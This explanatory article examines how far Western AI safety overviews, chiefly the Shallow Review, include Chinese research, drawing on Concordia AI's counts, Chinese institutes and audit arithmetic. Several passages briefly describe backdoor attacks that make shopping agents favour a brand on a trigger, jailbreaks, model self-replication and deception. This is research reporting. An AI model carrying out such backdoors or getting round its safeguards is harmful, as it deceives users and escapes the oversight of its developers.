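# Coverage of Chinese and other non-English AI safety research in Western overviews of the field

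## What is a field overview, and which research is said to be missing?

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems can cause harm, whether by accident, through misuse or through loss of human control, and of how to prevent it. Thousands of papers appear each year, far more than anyone can read, so researchers, funders and governments turn to *field overviews*, which are surveys, systematic reviews, databases, maps and expert reports that describe all or much of the field. Teams in North America and Europe write several of the best-known ones, in English. Many readers will know the field only through an overview, so it matters how much work these overviews include from China and from other countries where researchers also publish in their own languages.

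The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025, an annual list of who is working on what, has only a short paragraph on China. Most of it is about companies, and a single sentence says that the country's academic safety scene is growing. In July 2026 Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety, announced the latest edition of a whole report on the same subject in its English newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. Papers from Chinese universities may appear elsewhere in the Shallow Review, under their topics, so measuring its coverage would require counting them.

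A *Western overview* is a field overview in English whose authors work mainly in North America, Europe or Australia. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2024) is an English-language survey of the field from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, and teams at universities in China also lead surveys in English. None of these is a Western overview, so a comparison that treats "in English" and "Western" as the same thing will misclassify them.

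### Four kinds of overview

A *systematic review* follows a written search procedure so that others can repeat the search. The reviewers choose databases and keywords, run the search, and discard results according to stated rules. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched Web of Science and Scopus, two large indexes of scholarly publications, for papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They completed the search in November 2023 and found 2,666 papers. They then added 117 by "snowballing", which means following references and citations outward from a few starting papers, in this case 11 they regarded as highly influential. After reading titles, abstracts and finally full texts, they kept 383.

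An overview's *inclusion rules* are the conditions a work must meet to be covered. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh listed three grounds for excluding a paper, which concern its focus, its motivation and how far its findings generalise. They did not list language, but their search terms were English and could not match a paper with no English title, abstract or keywords, so the search may in effect exclude papers by language. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) explicitly excluded non-English documents from *The AI Risk Repository* because they lacked the resources to retrieve and translate them.

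Even a systematic review depends on whom the reviewers know. In the 2026 version of their repository, Slattery and colleagues drew 1,725 risks from 74 documents. They found only 21 of those documents through the keyword search and 13 by following references and citations, while experts recommended the other 40. The team intends the repository for developers, regulators, auditors and other researchers, some of whom might use its categories as a checklist.

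A *list of research agendas*, such as the Shallow Review, relies more openly on judgement. Its editors collect papers and posts, group them by line of research, and ask specialists what they have missed. This suits a young field where much of the discussion takes place on web forums, which Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge their own review does not cover. The typical user is a newcomer choosing a topic or someone looking for people to contact. Other surveyors also use these lists. Chen and colleagues compared their framework with eleven earlier works, including the 2024 Shallow Review and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review. An omission in one overview can therefore be repeated in the next.

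A *publication database* covers far more papers but describes each in far less detail. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), maintains one that tracks AI safety among other topics. The Observatory explains in *How we define AI safety tools* that the field has no journal of record and no agreed boundary, so its staff had to write their own definition and train a classifier, a program that sorts papers into categories, to apply it. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, another example, used a language model to classify every paper accepted at three leading machine learning conferences from 2019 through 2026, based on its title and abstract. The model labelled 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as AI safety papers.

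Journalists and statistics sites rely on databases because they make it possible to compare countries. The news outlet Semafor based its 2024 story *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* on a Georgetown study that drew on records of 260 million scholarly articles. Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) reproduces CSET's country figures for AI research in general, with warnings that CSET's models run only on articles with an English title or abstract and that many Chinese journals are absent from the underlying sources. A paper in Chinese can meet the language requirement if it has an English abstract, but it may still be excluded because its journal is absent.

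The *expert report* is the kind of overview that reaches governments most directly. The leading example is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). It grew out of a mandate from the governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. More than 30 writers choose the evidence. Outside specialists comment on early drafts, and a consolidated draft then goes to senior advisers, companies, civil society groups, and a panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. In a notice updated in June 2026, Australia's Department of Industry presents the report as scientific information to support policymaking.

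The International AI Safety Report is a Western overview by the make-up of its writing team, though less so than the others. China nominated a member of the panel, two of the senior advisers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and one of the writers works at Concordia AI. However, the 18 companies that reviewed the draft include two from South Korea and none from China. The involvement of Chinese experts should make it easier to notice Chinese research, but it doesn't show how much of that research the report cites.

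### What makes a paper "Chinese"?

People use the label "Chinese" to refer to the institution where an author works, the author's nationality, or the language of the text. Suppose a Chinese citizen at the University of Toronto and a German citizen at Tsinghua write a paper in English on how to detect deception in language models. The paper is Chinese by one author's nationality and the other's institution, but not by language.

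- **By institution**, the paper is Chinese because of the German author. Under the rule that Our World in Data describes, it counts once for China and once for Canada, so a single paper adds two to the countries' combined total.
- **By nationality**, it is also Chinese, but because of the author in Toronto.
- **By language**, it is not Chinese at all.

If the German author had moved to Munich shortly before publication, the same text would be counted by institution under Germany instead of China. If the two had published only in Chinese, in a Chinese journal, the paper would be classed as Chinese by language and a search limited to English would miss it, even though the authors and their employers were the same.

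Research is usually counted by institution, mainly because papers list their authors' affiliations but not their nationalities. *China-affiliated research* is work in any language with at least one author at an institution in China. This leaves out the many Chinese researchers who work abroad, so the figures do not measure research by nationality. Affiliation and nationality are easy to confuse. In the notes to its country table on *AI safety*, for example, the Emerging Technology Observatory states that it counts articles by the country of the author's organisation, but then adds that some articles lack information about "author nationality".

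### Three kinds of missing work

People who complain that an overview ignores Chinese research may mean any of three bodies of work. Overviews omit them for different reasons, and a remedy for one omission may not help with the others.

*Chinese-language research* is work that appears only in Chinese. It tends to drop out before anyone has judged it, because the index does not carry the journal, the search keywords do not match, or an inclusion rule removes whatever is not in English. To include this work, a team has to search Chinese databases with Chinese terms and have someone who can read the results, which takes time and money. Slattery and colleagues gave this reason for their English-only rule. It is a real constraint for a small team, but it does not show that the excluded papers are unimportant.

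*English-language papers from Chinese institutions* are a different case. In the Observatory's count of English-language AI safety articles from 2019 to 2024, Carnegie Mellon University comes first among organisations with 646, followed by Tsinghua with 588 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 494. Any team with a search engine can find and read these papers. If an overview omits them, the reason must be how the reviewers selected papers: which starting papers they followed, which experts they asked, and which topics they counted as safety.

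Citation habits may also contribute to the omissions. Zhao and Gu (2022), in *One Venue, Two Conferences*, found that American and Chinese institutions under-cite each other's work at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference where everyone publishes in English. The tendency to cite work from one's own country more than its share of the literature would predict is called *home bias*. *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact* (2026) reports home bias in every country studied, and China's is no stronger than that of other major producers of research. An overview that begins with a few well-known papers and follows citations will inherit whatever bias those citations contain. Translation would not correct this, but starting from a wider set of papers or checking the finished list against a database might.

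The last body of work is *Chinese grey literature*, meaning reports, standards, test results and company documents that appear outside journals and conferences. Some of it reaches English readers somewhat haphazardly. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, issued a report on AI safety governance in 2025. The political scientist Jeff Ding translated the first half of a slide version for the newsletter ChinAI after readers voted for it, and asked for volunteers to help with the full report. In other cases, English readers get only a summary. For example, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* described a state-affiliated think tank's safety report and its tests of coding models.

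The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety and security, so Ding translates the subject of the institute's report as "safety/security". Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, does the same where the context is ambiguous, because a text on AI *anquan* may be about anything from extreme risks to cybersecurity or politically sensitive content.

Official documents can also reach English readers late. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* lists a set of guidelines for AI standards that appeared in Chinese in July 2024 and in CSET's English translation in October 2025. Translation is not always the cause of the delay. According to CSET, China's standards body has often waited months to release the full text of new standards for generative AI safety, and until then readers of Chinese can't read it either.

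Overviews can also miss documents that are available in English. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, examined the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which two bodies under China's internet regulator released in September 2025 with an official English translation. (Version 3.0 followed in September 2026.) Version 2.0 covers nearly thirty risks and pairs them with countermeasures. Slattery and colleagues accept reports as well as papers, so the English version of such a framework could qualify for their repository. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh worked mainly from indexes of peer-reviewed research, so they would probably not have found a similar document in either language. A team that wants to cover grey literature therefore needs to monitor the bodies that issue it, accept documents that no journal has reviewed, and arrange for translation where there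 is none.

### Measuring how much is missing

A count of Chinese papers in an overview is hard to interpret without knowing how many were available. The *representation ratio* accounts for this by dividing a group's share of the works an overview cites or lists by the group's share of the works available. A ratio of 1 means coverage is proportional, and a ratio below 1 means the group makes up a smaller share of the overview than of the available literature.

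In an invented field of 1,000 papers, 200 (20%) are China-affiliated. An overview of the field lists 50 papers, of which 5 (10%) are China-affiliated. The representation ratio is 0.10 ÷ 0.20 = 0.5, half the ratio of 1 that proportional coverage would give. A random selection of 50 papers would include five or fewer China-affiliated ones about one time in twenty, so the low ratio could be due to chance. It may also reflect the overview's subject rather than neglect, for example if the overview covers only loss of control and most of the 200 papers are about something else.

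The ratio also depends on which papers count as available. Suppose the 1,000 papers are only those in English, and another 250 exist only in Chinese. China-affiliated work then makes up 450 of 1,250 papers, or 36%, and the ratio for the same overview falls from 0.5 to about 0.28. The lower figure reflects both the editors' choices among papers they could read and the absence of papers they never searched for.

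## How much AI safety research is done in China, and who reports on it?

Calculating a representation ratio for Chinese research requires knowing how much of it exists. *Frontier AI safety* is research on severe risks from the most capable general-purpose models, such as misuse for weapons or loss of human control. The main source on this research in China is Concordia AI, a social enterprise that promotes international cooperation on AI safety and has published reports in English on the Chinese field since 2023.

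### Concordia AI's counts

Concordia Consulting, as the organisation was then called, published the first *State of AI Safety in China* in October 2023. Concordia knew of no earlier attempt to map the whole field in China. Much of the report, which is about 160 pages long, covers regulation, diplomacy, company practice, and the views of experts and the public. Its section on technical research identifies at least thirteen notable labs that had released safety papers over the previous year. These labs had done internationally notable work on robustness, a system's ability to withstand hostile or unusual inputs. Some Chinese researchers had also begun to test Chinese language models for safety, though not for dangerous capabilities.

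Concordia added a dataset of papers in the second edition, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a set of 107 slides from May of that year. Its staff collected papers and preprints from April 2023 onwards to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially. They kept those that studied large general-purpose models or AI models for scientific research, and dropped work on smaller models, even where it was relevant to safety, to give the dataset a clear boundary. They also had to separate the two senses of *anquan*. They included research on harm that an AI system might cause but left out most research on protecting AI systems, such as work on guarding a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) against theft. They kept research on attacks that trick a model into misbehaving and on the use of models for cyberattacks.

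Under these rules, Concordia counted an average of 6 papers a month over the first seven months and nearly 15 a month over the next six, or about 130 in all. This is an undercount of Chinese safety research in the broad sense, so comparing it with a Western database that includes work on small models or security makes China's output look smaller than it is.

Concordia also listed the groups behind the papers. The last two or three names on a machine learning paper usually belong to the senior researchers who guided it. Concordia called them "anchor" authors and listed a group if at least one of its researchers had anchored three or more papers. The 2023 list, which used a much looser standard, had thirteen groups. Concordia removed five for lack of recent papers, merged two at Tsinghua University because the same professor led the relevant work at both, and added four new ones, for a total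 of eleven. The list shrank because the rule was stricter, and Concordia's data showed interest spreading to more groups.

In a review of 2024, Concordia AI extended the dataset to mid-December. Output had risen from about 7 papers a month in 2023 to 18 a month in 2024, but it held steady through 2024, and Concordia thought interest might have levelled off after the surge that followed ChatGPT. Concordia released its 2026 edition, with an interactive website, on 14 July 2026. The news outlet EconoTimes gives the main counts in *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Concordia found that output had since grown, to around 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026. It listed 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities, and Shanghai AI Lab, a government-backed research institute, had co-authored roughly one paper in ten.

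| Period | Frontier safety papers per month | Key groups in the report for that period |
|---|---|---|
| April to about October 2023 | 6 (average) | 13, under a looser rule |
| About November 2023 to April 2024 | nearly 15 (average) | 11 |
| 2024 | 18 (average) | 24 |
| June 2025 | around 36 (one month) | not given |
| April 2026 | 57 (one month) | 28 |

These figures are not directly comparable, because the earlier ones are averages over many months and the last two are for single months, which chance and conference deadlines can push up or down. If papers appeared at random and at a constant rate, the counts for two months would differ by 21 or more about one time in thirty. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the latest rise, but an unusually low first month or an unusually high second month would exaggerate it.

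It is also unclear whether Concordia kept the same definition throughout. The 2024 edition refers to contributions from "Chinese authors", while the review of 2024 refers to papers by "Chinese institutions". The rule may have changed, or only its wording. EconoTimes reports the 2026 counts without giving the rules used to produce them.

The group counts give some reason to suspect a change. Monthly output roughly tripled between 2024 and April 2026, but the number of key groups rose only from 24 to 28. With the threshold still at three papers, many more groups should have reached it, unless a few large groups wrote most of the new papers. The earlier rise from 11 groups to 24 may overstate growth. Concordia's dataset covered about thirteen months in May 2024 and about twenty by December. If it counted every paper since April 2023, a group that anchored one paper every six months would have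 missed the first list and made the second without publishing any faster.

The count could have grown somewhat even under a constant definition, because more safety work would have qualified as researchers moved to large models. For example, a researcher studying attacks on a small image classifier in 2023 was not counted, but would be after switching to a large language model. The rise from 6 papers a month to 57 is too large to be explained by these effects alone, so Chinese frontier safety research has almost certainly grown a great deal, though the exact multiple is not a reliable growth rate.

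The word "Chinese" is also ambiguous. Concordia's 2024 list includes a team at ByteDance, the Beijing company that created TikTok, but the researchers who did the relevant work were in the United States, so Concordia left the team off its map of groups by city. The list also includes Microsoft Research Asia, an American company's lab in Beijing. A count of China-affiliated research would include Microsoft's papers from Beijing and might exclude ByteDance's.

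### The main groups and their work

Most of the groups on the 2024 list are university labs, mainly at Tsinghua and Peking University in Beijing and at Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong in Shanghai. Only two groups were at private companies in May 2024, and five at the end of that year. The paragraph on China in the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety is mostly about companies, the part of the Chinese field with the fewest key groups.

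The largest share of papers in the 2024 edition concerned *alignment*, the attempt to control what AI systems tend to do. Yang Yaodong at Peking University wrote about how weaker models might correct stronger ones. Groups at Fudan and ByteDance worked on *unlearning*, the removal of particular knowledge or behaviour from a trained model. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, included one of ByteDance's unlearning papers in a list of the best machine learning safety papers of 2023. Research on *interpretability*, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, was scarce, partly because much Chinese work on the subject uses smaller models, which Concordia's rule excluded.

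Shanghai AI Lab is best known in this field for its benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. The subjects covered in SALAD-Bench include toxic content, biological and chemical weapons, malware and psychological manipulation. Testers judge whether each of a model's answers is safe, and can then compare models by their share of safe answers. The lab's FLAMES benchmark tests models in Chinese and adds values such as harmony to the usual standards of harmlessness. The papers on both benchmarks are in English, so an English-only search can find even research that tests models in Chinese.

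A model can pass tests of this kind and still contain a hidden fault. In a *backdoor attack*, someone tampers with a model's training so that it behaves normally until a trigger appears, then does what the attacker wants. Researchers at Peking University and WeChat AI studied such attacks on *agents*, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using other software. An attacker might train a shopping agent to favour one brand whenever a customer asks for shoes, and the purchase would look ordinary to the customer. The team tried several forms of attack and had substantial success against agents that shop on the web or use software tools.

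Another group at Peking University, the Computer Vision and Digital Art Lab, examined what language models represent internally. As a model reads a text, its internal units take on numerical values called activations. The researchers asked whether these values carry information about beliefs. They used linear decoding, which gives each activation *h* a weight *w* and adds up the products:

score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

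The weights and the constant *b* come from examples where the right answer is known, and the sign of the score is the prediction for new cases. The method worked, which suggests that language models have some of what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what others believe. Successful decoding shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Researchers usually test that by altering the activations and watching what the model does.

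Agents became a more common topic during 2024, when 17 papers in Concordia's dataset had "agent" in the title. Interpretability research also grew, from a low base, and several papers dealt with the risks of AI in chemistry and other sciences.

By 2026 China's standards work also covered AI agents. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published a 90-page report on the safety and security of autonomous agents, which Concordia's newsletter summarised in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, chairs a new standards group whose vice-chairs come from state bodies, including a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. According to *AI Safety in China #26*, he used the group's first meeting to call for anticipating frontier risks. Zhou's lab contributed to a tenth of the counted papers, but a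 count of papers leaves out the standards he helps to write.

### Government-linked institutes

Britain and the United States set up government AI safety institutes in late 2023 to test advanced models and research their risks. China had no such institute at first, so foreign officials did not know whom to approach as a counterpart. The 2024 study *Chinese AISI Counterparts* reviewed open sources to find government-linked Chinese institutions that did similar work. It looked for three functions: technical research including evaluations, safety standards, and international cooperation.

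They recommended five institutions. They considered Shanghai AI Lab the most promising partner for technical research and TC260 the most promising for standards. For international cooperation, they suggested the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed institute that develops large models, and Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, which does policy research. For evaluations, they recommended the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry.

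The last of these runs a testing platform called Fangsheng. Its safety tests cover gender bias, violent content, and "public order and morality", which a Chinese state body may interpret differently from a Western one. Some questions appear to test whether a model asks for rights of its own or shows hostility to humans. The study took these questions as a possible sign of concern about loss of control.

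The study's footnotes also show that a language barrier is most likely to matter for the Academy's work. They cite papers in English for Shanghai AI Lab's benchmarks, but Chinese reports for the Academy, and a post on WeChat, the Chinese messaging and publishing platform, for the first results of the Academy's safety benchmark. An overview that accepts only papers in English could include the lab but miss nearly everything the Academy has done.

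*Chinese AISI Counterparts* is a guide to possible partners rather than a ranking of research. Its researchers judged Peng Cheng Lab a less suitable partner because of the lab's close links to the Chinese military. But people at the lab have worked on safety, and its director, Gao Wen, co-wrote a 2021 article on technical countermeasures to the risks of artificial general intelligence. The article is too old to be in Concordia's dataset.

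The China AI Safety and Development Association, which its representatives described as the country's version of an AI safety institute, debuted in February 2025 alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris. Its Chinese name translates literally as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which puts development first and describes its structure more accurately. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the association, drawing on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents.

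The association links existing institutions, which remain independent. Its members include Tsinghua, Shanghai AI Lab, the Beijing Academy and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, so it includes most of the institutions that the 2024 study had recommended a few months earlier. Singer and colleagues were more surprised to find the China Center for Information Industry Development, a ministry body with little connection to AI. They suggest that it may provide administrative support, or represent the interests of industrial development among members more concerned with safety. Tsinghua is central to the association, whose address and telephone number are both at the university. The association's leading figures include Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science, and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs.

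The association's main task is to represent China in international discussions. Unlike the British and American institutes, it did not appear to test models itself, though several of its members do. Singer and colleagues found that its leaders credibly claim government support, but that its exact relationship with the government remains unclear. They suggested that the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 would be an early test of its influence at home. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the event reports that the association hosted the conference's first plenary session on AI safety. Hosting it was a sign of standing but gave the association no authority over Chinese developers. In October, Singer and colleagues still saw obstacles to turning its ambition into influence (*Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, 2025).

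Anyone compiling an overview will find little by searching for publications by "China's AI safety institute", because the association's members publish their research and tests under their own names.

### What a count of papers misses

Concordia takes part in the field it reports on. Its chief executive, Brian Tse, handed the 2023 report to other attendees at the British AI Safety Summit, and its staff have briefed organisations such as Google DeepMind and the Brookings Institution. In October 2026 a delegation visited OpenAI to brief employees, as Maxwell (2026) reported in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks*. Concordia has also worked with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, one of the institutions it writes about, to collect examples of good practice in managing frontier risks. Evidence that Chinese safety research is good and growing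 strengthens the case for cooperation, and Concordia would find it awkward to criticise its partners harshly.

This matters least for Concordia's counts, because it published its 2024 dataset and method, so a sceptic can check the list and remove papers. It has also reported unfavourable findings about the field, such as the shortage of interpretability research and the five groups that no longer qualified.

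Concordia's judgement of quality has weaker support. In 2024 it looked up the career honours of the anchor authors and found that eight of the eleven groups had someone with a best-paper award or nomination at a major conference, or a place in a Stanford ranking of the most cited scientists. It inferred that the groups' future safety research would probably be good. But such honours reward past work, often on other subjects, and Concordia itself called them incomplete and lagging measures. A better test would be to have specialists read a sample of the papers without knowing where they came from.

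Papers are also a poor guide to what companies do, since a country can produce dozens of safety papers a month while its developers disclose very little about the models people use. SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It could match a published safety result to a specific model in only 31 cases, or 3.6%, and only nine of those models had a result available by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run tests in private. The total also includes years when few developers anywhere published such results, so the percentage doesn't measure current practice.

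Staff numbers are harder to find. In *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, CMLKevin and Sun (2026) estimate that the main Chinese AI companies each have only five to ten people working on alignment and reducing harm. They run a Chinese AI safety community, and employees of these companies take their courses, so they are in a position to hear about staffing. But they describe the figure only as their own estimate, and they wrote the post partly to attract donations and investment for a project to address the shortage.

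There seems to be very little AI safety research in China outside universities and companies. In an October 2026 essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino argued that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money". Few foundations support them, and there are few established full-time jobs. Corvino thinks the funding structure and the rules for non-profits favour work inside established institutions, while firms that sell safety services depend on finding paying customers.

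According to EconoTimes, a foreign non-profit must either register an office in China or file each temporary activity through a Chinese partner, and money for a temporary project must pass through the partner's bank account. An American or British foundation therefore cannot send a grant directly to a researcher in Shanghai, as it might to one in Berlin. Chinese donors could fill the gap in principle. By one estimate, they gave goods and money worth 151 billion yuan to social organisations and Red Cross bodies in 2023, of which 14.6 billion went to scientific research. But the figures have no separate entry for AI safety, so they are not evidence for or against Corvino's claim.

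Twenty of the 28 groups on Concordia's list are at universities, which fits Corvino's account but is weak evidence for it, because the list favours senior academics who are last author on several papers a year. An independent researcher who wrote two good papers, or published only on a forum, would not appear on it however much funding was available.

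## How much of this work appears in Western overviews?

Nobody appears to have published a full audit of how much Chinese research a Western overview contains. An auditor would have to check the author affiliations for every listed work, and some overviews list hundreds. The available evidence is how each overview's team searched, what it decided to leave out, and which Chinese institutions appear in the overview.

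The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety is the easiest overview to examine because its team has released the code, the links they considered, and a description of the method.

### How the Shallow Review finds papers

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), by the research consultancy Arb Research, covers work from 30 November 2024 to 30 November 2025, with a few exceptions. It sorts this work into about 70 *research agendas*, each a body of work with similar methods or aims, or the same central people. The team spent about two hours on each entry and says it lacks specialist knowledge of almost all of them.

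Its scope is narrower than the words "AI safety" suggest. Arb Research looks for technical work meant to stop future AI systems from causing large unintended harm, and leaves out misuse, policy, standards and security. It uses only public material, mostly papers and blog posts, which the team drew from these sources:

- every paper on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers without waiting for a journal, that had "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract;
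- every paper by about 120 AI safety researchers;
- every post on the Alignment Forum and every post about AI on LessWrong, two linked discussion sites in English;
- links that four people who follow the field had collected, several conference and workshop pages, and a year of Twitter.

None of these rules mentions language or country, and *Methodology*, the page on the review's website that sets them out, lists neither as a limitation. But the search could hardly find research that exists only in Chinese, because the search phrases and the forums are in English.

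English-language papers from Chinese institutions had a better chance, but the search could find them only if they contained its terms. Two of these, "AI safety" and "AI alignment", are common phrases among people who worry about future systems. *Methodology* also mentions a search of arXiv for the word "alignment" on its own, which would have found papers on "safety alignment". But a paper on how to stop a chatbot from helping with a crime may refer throughout to "LLM safety" or "jailbreaks" (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). The search would miss such a paper, whichever country it came from, because neither phrase contains a search term. The paper could still enter the review if one of the 120 researchers had written it, or if someone had shared it on a forum or on Twitter, which the Chinese government blocks. Those routes favour people whom the English-speaking safety community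 already follows.

After collecting the links, the team used a language model to discard irrelevant ones and assign the rest to agendas. This step made systematic omissions, so the editors set the filter cautiously and then checked the remaining links by hand. They give the size of the collection as 3,300 candidate links in one place and more than 2,000 in another, of which about 700 made it into the review.

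The size of the finished list is uncertain too, because Arb Research also gives it as about 800 links. The output counts under each heading add up to 826, but some works appear under several headings. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a paper from OpenAI, appears under four. Such repeats probably explain much of the difference between 700 and 826.

Ten friends of the team who work in AI safety read a draft, and the team then asked 50 technical researchers to check the parts they knew best. This is a sensible way to catch errors, but reviewers can point out a missing Chinese paper only if they have heard of it. Arb Research warns readers not to infer much about a paper's relevance from its absence. That is fair for any single paper, but if Chinese papers were absent much more often than comparable papers from elsewhere, that would be evidence that the search was less likely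 to find them.

### Where Chinese research appears in the review

The review's section on large AI companies has an entry for China. The section lists 13 outputs for OpenAI, 14 for Google DeepMind, 21 for Anthropic and 6 for Meta, but none for China or for Elon Musk's company xAI. The entries for individual Western companies also describe their safety teams and risk frameworks, and name some of their researchers. The China entry gives no comparable information about any of the seven companies it covers.

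Most of it concerns how well those companies' models perform. Arb Research ranks models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Baidu and others against Western ones and questions some of their benchmark results. It says that the companies often do not try to make their models safe, and that they release the weights as soon as training ends. The only safety test it mentions is a very basic one in which testers attacked a MiniMax model, and the model did fine.

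SemiAnalysis found that leading Chinese developers rarely publish safety results, which gives this judgement some support. The entry is much less useful as a guide to research, because it names no universities or papers, and most of the key groups on Concordia AI's list are at universities.

Chinese research does appear elsewhere in the review, listed by subject. The entry on self-replication, which concerns whether an AI system could copy itself to other computers, names thirteen researchers, three of whom (Xudong Pan, Jiarun Dai and Yihe Fan) work at Fudan University in Shanghai. The section on extracting hidden knowledge from models includes *When Thinking LLMs Lie*, by a team at Peking University. *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by three researchers at Alibaba, appears under two headings. It is a safety paper about using arguments between AI systems to help a weaker model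 supervise a stronger one. The paragraph on Alibaba in the China entry discusses the company's Qwen model but does not mention the paper.

Chinese institutions also receive brief mentions. Arb Research lists Peking University among the funders of tests for knowledge of biological and chemical weapons, and the National Natural Science Foundation of China among the funders of research on deception. It cross-references the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment in an entry on the work of AE Studio, an American company, where a reader interested in Chinese laboratories would be unlikely to look.

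The review includes Chinese research, but a reader who looks up "China" in it will not find that research and may conclude that there is very little.

### Why the list does not give a count

The Shallow Review lists titles and authors but not affiliations, and it usually names only the first author of a paper with many. An auditor who looked only at first authors would therefore miss some international work. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, for example, is listed under Joshua Clymer, an American researcher, followed by "et al.", but it is China-affiliated because Xudong Pan of Fudan is a co-author.

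Guessing from surnames would be worse, because it would count researchers with Chinese names who work abroad and miss foreigners who work in China.

Some of the printed names are also wrong. A paper on *inoculation prompting*, a method that asks a model to misbehave during training so that it behaves better afterwards, appears once under Nevan Wichers and once under Said Boulite. In the section that names Boulite, the review credits *LongSafety*, a paper on keeping models safe when they handle long texts, to Mansour Sharabiani and two others. Its first authors, Mianqiu Huang and Xiaoran Liu of Fudan, appear only in the section's general list of names. An auditor relying on the printed credits would therefore miss a Chinese paper that the editors had included.

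A sample would be enough to detect a large shortfall. If someone drew 100 of the 700 items at random and found that 15 had at least one author at an institution in China, the true share for the whole list would probably lie between about 9% and 23%. The auditor would first have to decide whether "China" includes Hong Kong, since *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, another paper on the list, comes from Hong Kong Polytechnic University. They would also have to decide how to treat forum posts, whose authors often give no employer and sometimes no real name. Counting these posts as non-Chinese would lower the Chinese share, while leaving them out would give the share among papers only.

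### Comparing 430 Chinese papers with 700 items worldwide

Another approach is to set the length of the list against Concordia's count of Chinese papers. Concordia counted around 36 Chinese frontier safety papers in June 2025, which falls within the review's twelve months. A full year at that rate would produce:

36 × 12 = 432 papers

If all of Concordia's papers were among the review's roughly 700 items, they would make up about 62% of the list. The list contains far too much work from Western companies, universities and forums for that, so a large share of Concordia's papers must be missing.

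The choice of month makes little difference to this result, even though Chinese output was rising and June could have been unusually busy or quiet. If output rose steadily from 18 papers a month in mid-2024 (that year's average) to the June figure, and then steadily to 57 in April 2026, the total for the same twelve months would also be about 430. The more serious problem is that Concordia and Arb Research counted different kinds of things.

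| | Concordia AI's count | The Shallow Review |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of work | Papers and preprints | Papers, blog posts and some other public material |
| Authors | Chinese researchers or institutions | Anyone |
| Subject | Safety of large general-purpose models and of AI for science, including misuse | Technical safety of future systems, excluding misuse and security |
| What gets in | Papers that meet the stated rules | Items the editors selected to illustrate each agenda |

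The entries for Concordia follow the rules of its 2024 edition, which may have changed since.

The two teams disagree about whether to count research on misuse. Concordia would count a Chinese test of whether a model will help someone plan a cyberattack, but Arb Research's stated scope excludes it. In practice, Arb Research's review is less strict and includes entries for weapons-related tests and attacks on current models.

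The Shallow Review's mix of subjects would also leave it with relatively few Chinese papers, even if its editors knew every Chinese paper and applied the same standard to all of them. Interpretability and closely related work accounts for 202 of its 826 outputs, or 24%. Sparse coding alone, a technique that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler, potentially understandable parts, has 44. Concordia found in 2024 that interpretability was scarce in its own dataset, though it grew later that year. The review also has a section on mathematical and philosophical theory, much of which consists of forum posts.

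That explanation is limited because the editors built their categories from the previous year's list, their own expertise and the papers they had collected. If they had already overlooked a line of research that is popular in China, it would be less likely to have its own category, and its absence would then look like a matter of scope.

The most important difference is the threshold for inclusion. Each list of papers in the review is headed "Some outputs", so Arb Research does not present it as complete. The review's length depends heavily on how hard the team looks. It had about 300 links in 2024 and about 800 in 2025, while *Methodology* puts the field's growth at around 20% a year, which would have taken 300 links to only 360. Unless that growth estimate is far too small, most of the increase must have come from a wider search or a lower threshold.

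A broader definition can produce a much longer list, as the Emerging Technology Observatory's database shows. Its figures for Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences together come to about 180 English-language articles a year (counting joint articles twice). Under that definition, these two institutions alone would fill a quarter of a 700-item list. The 700 figure is therefore not a count of the world's AI safety papers, and dividing 430 by it does not give China's share.

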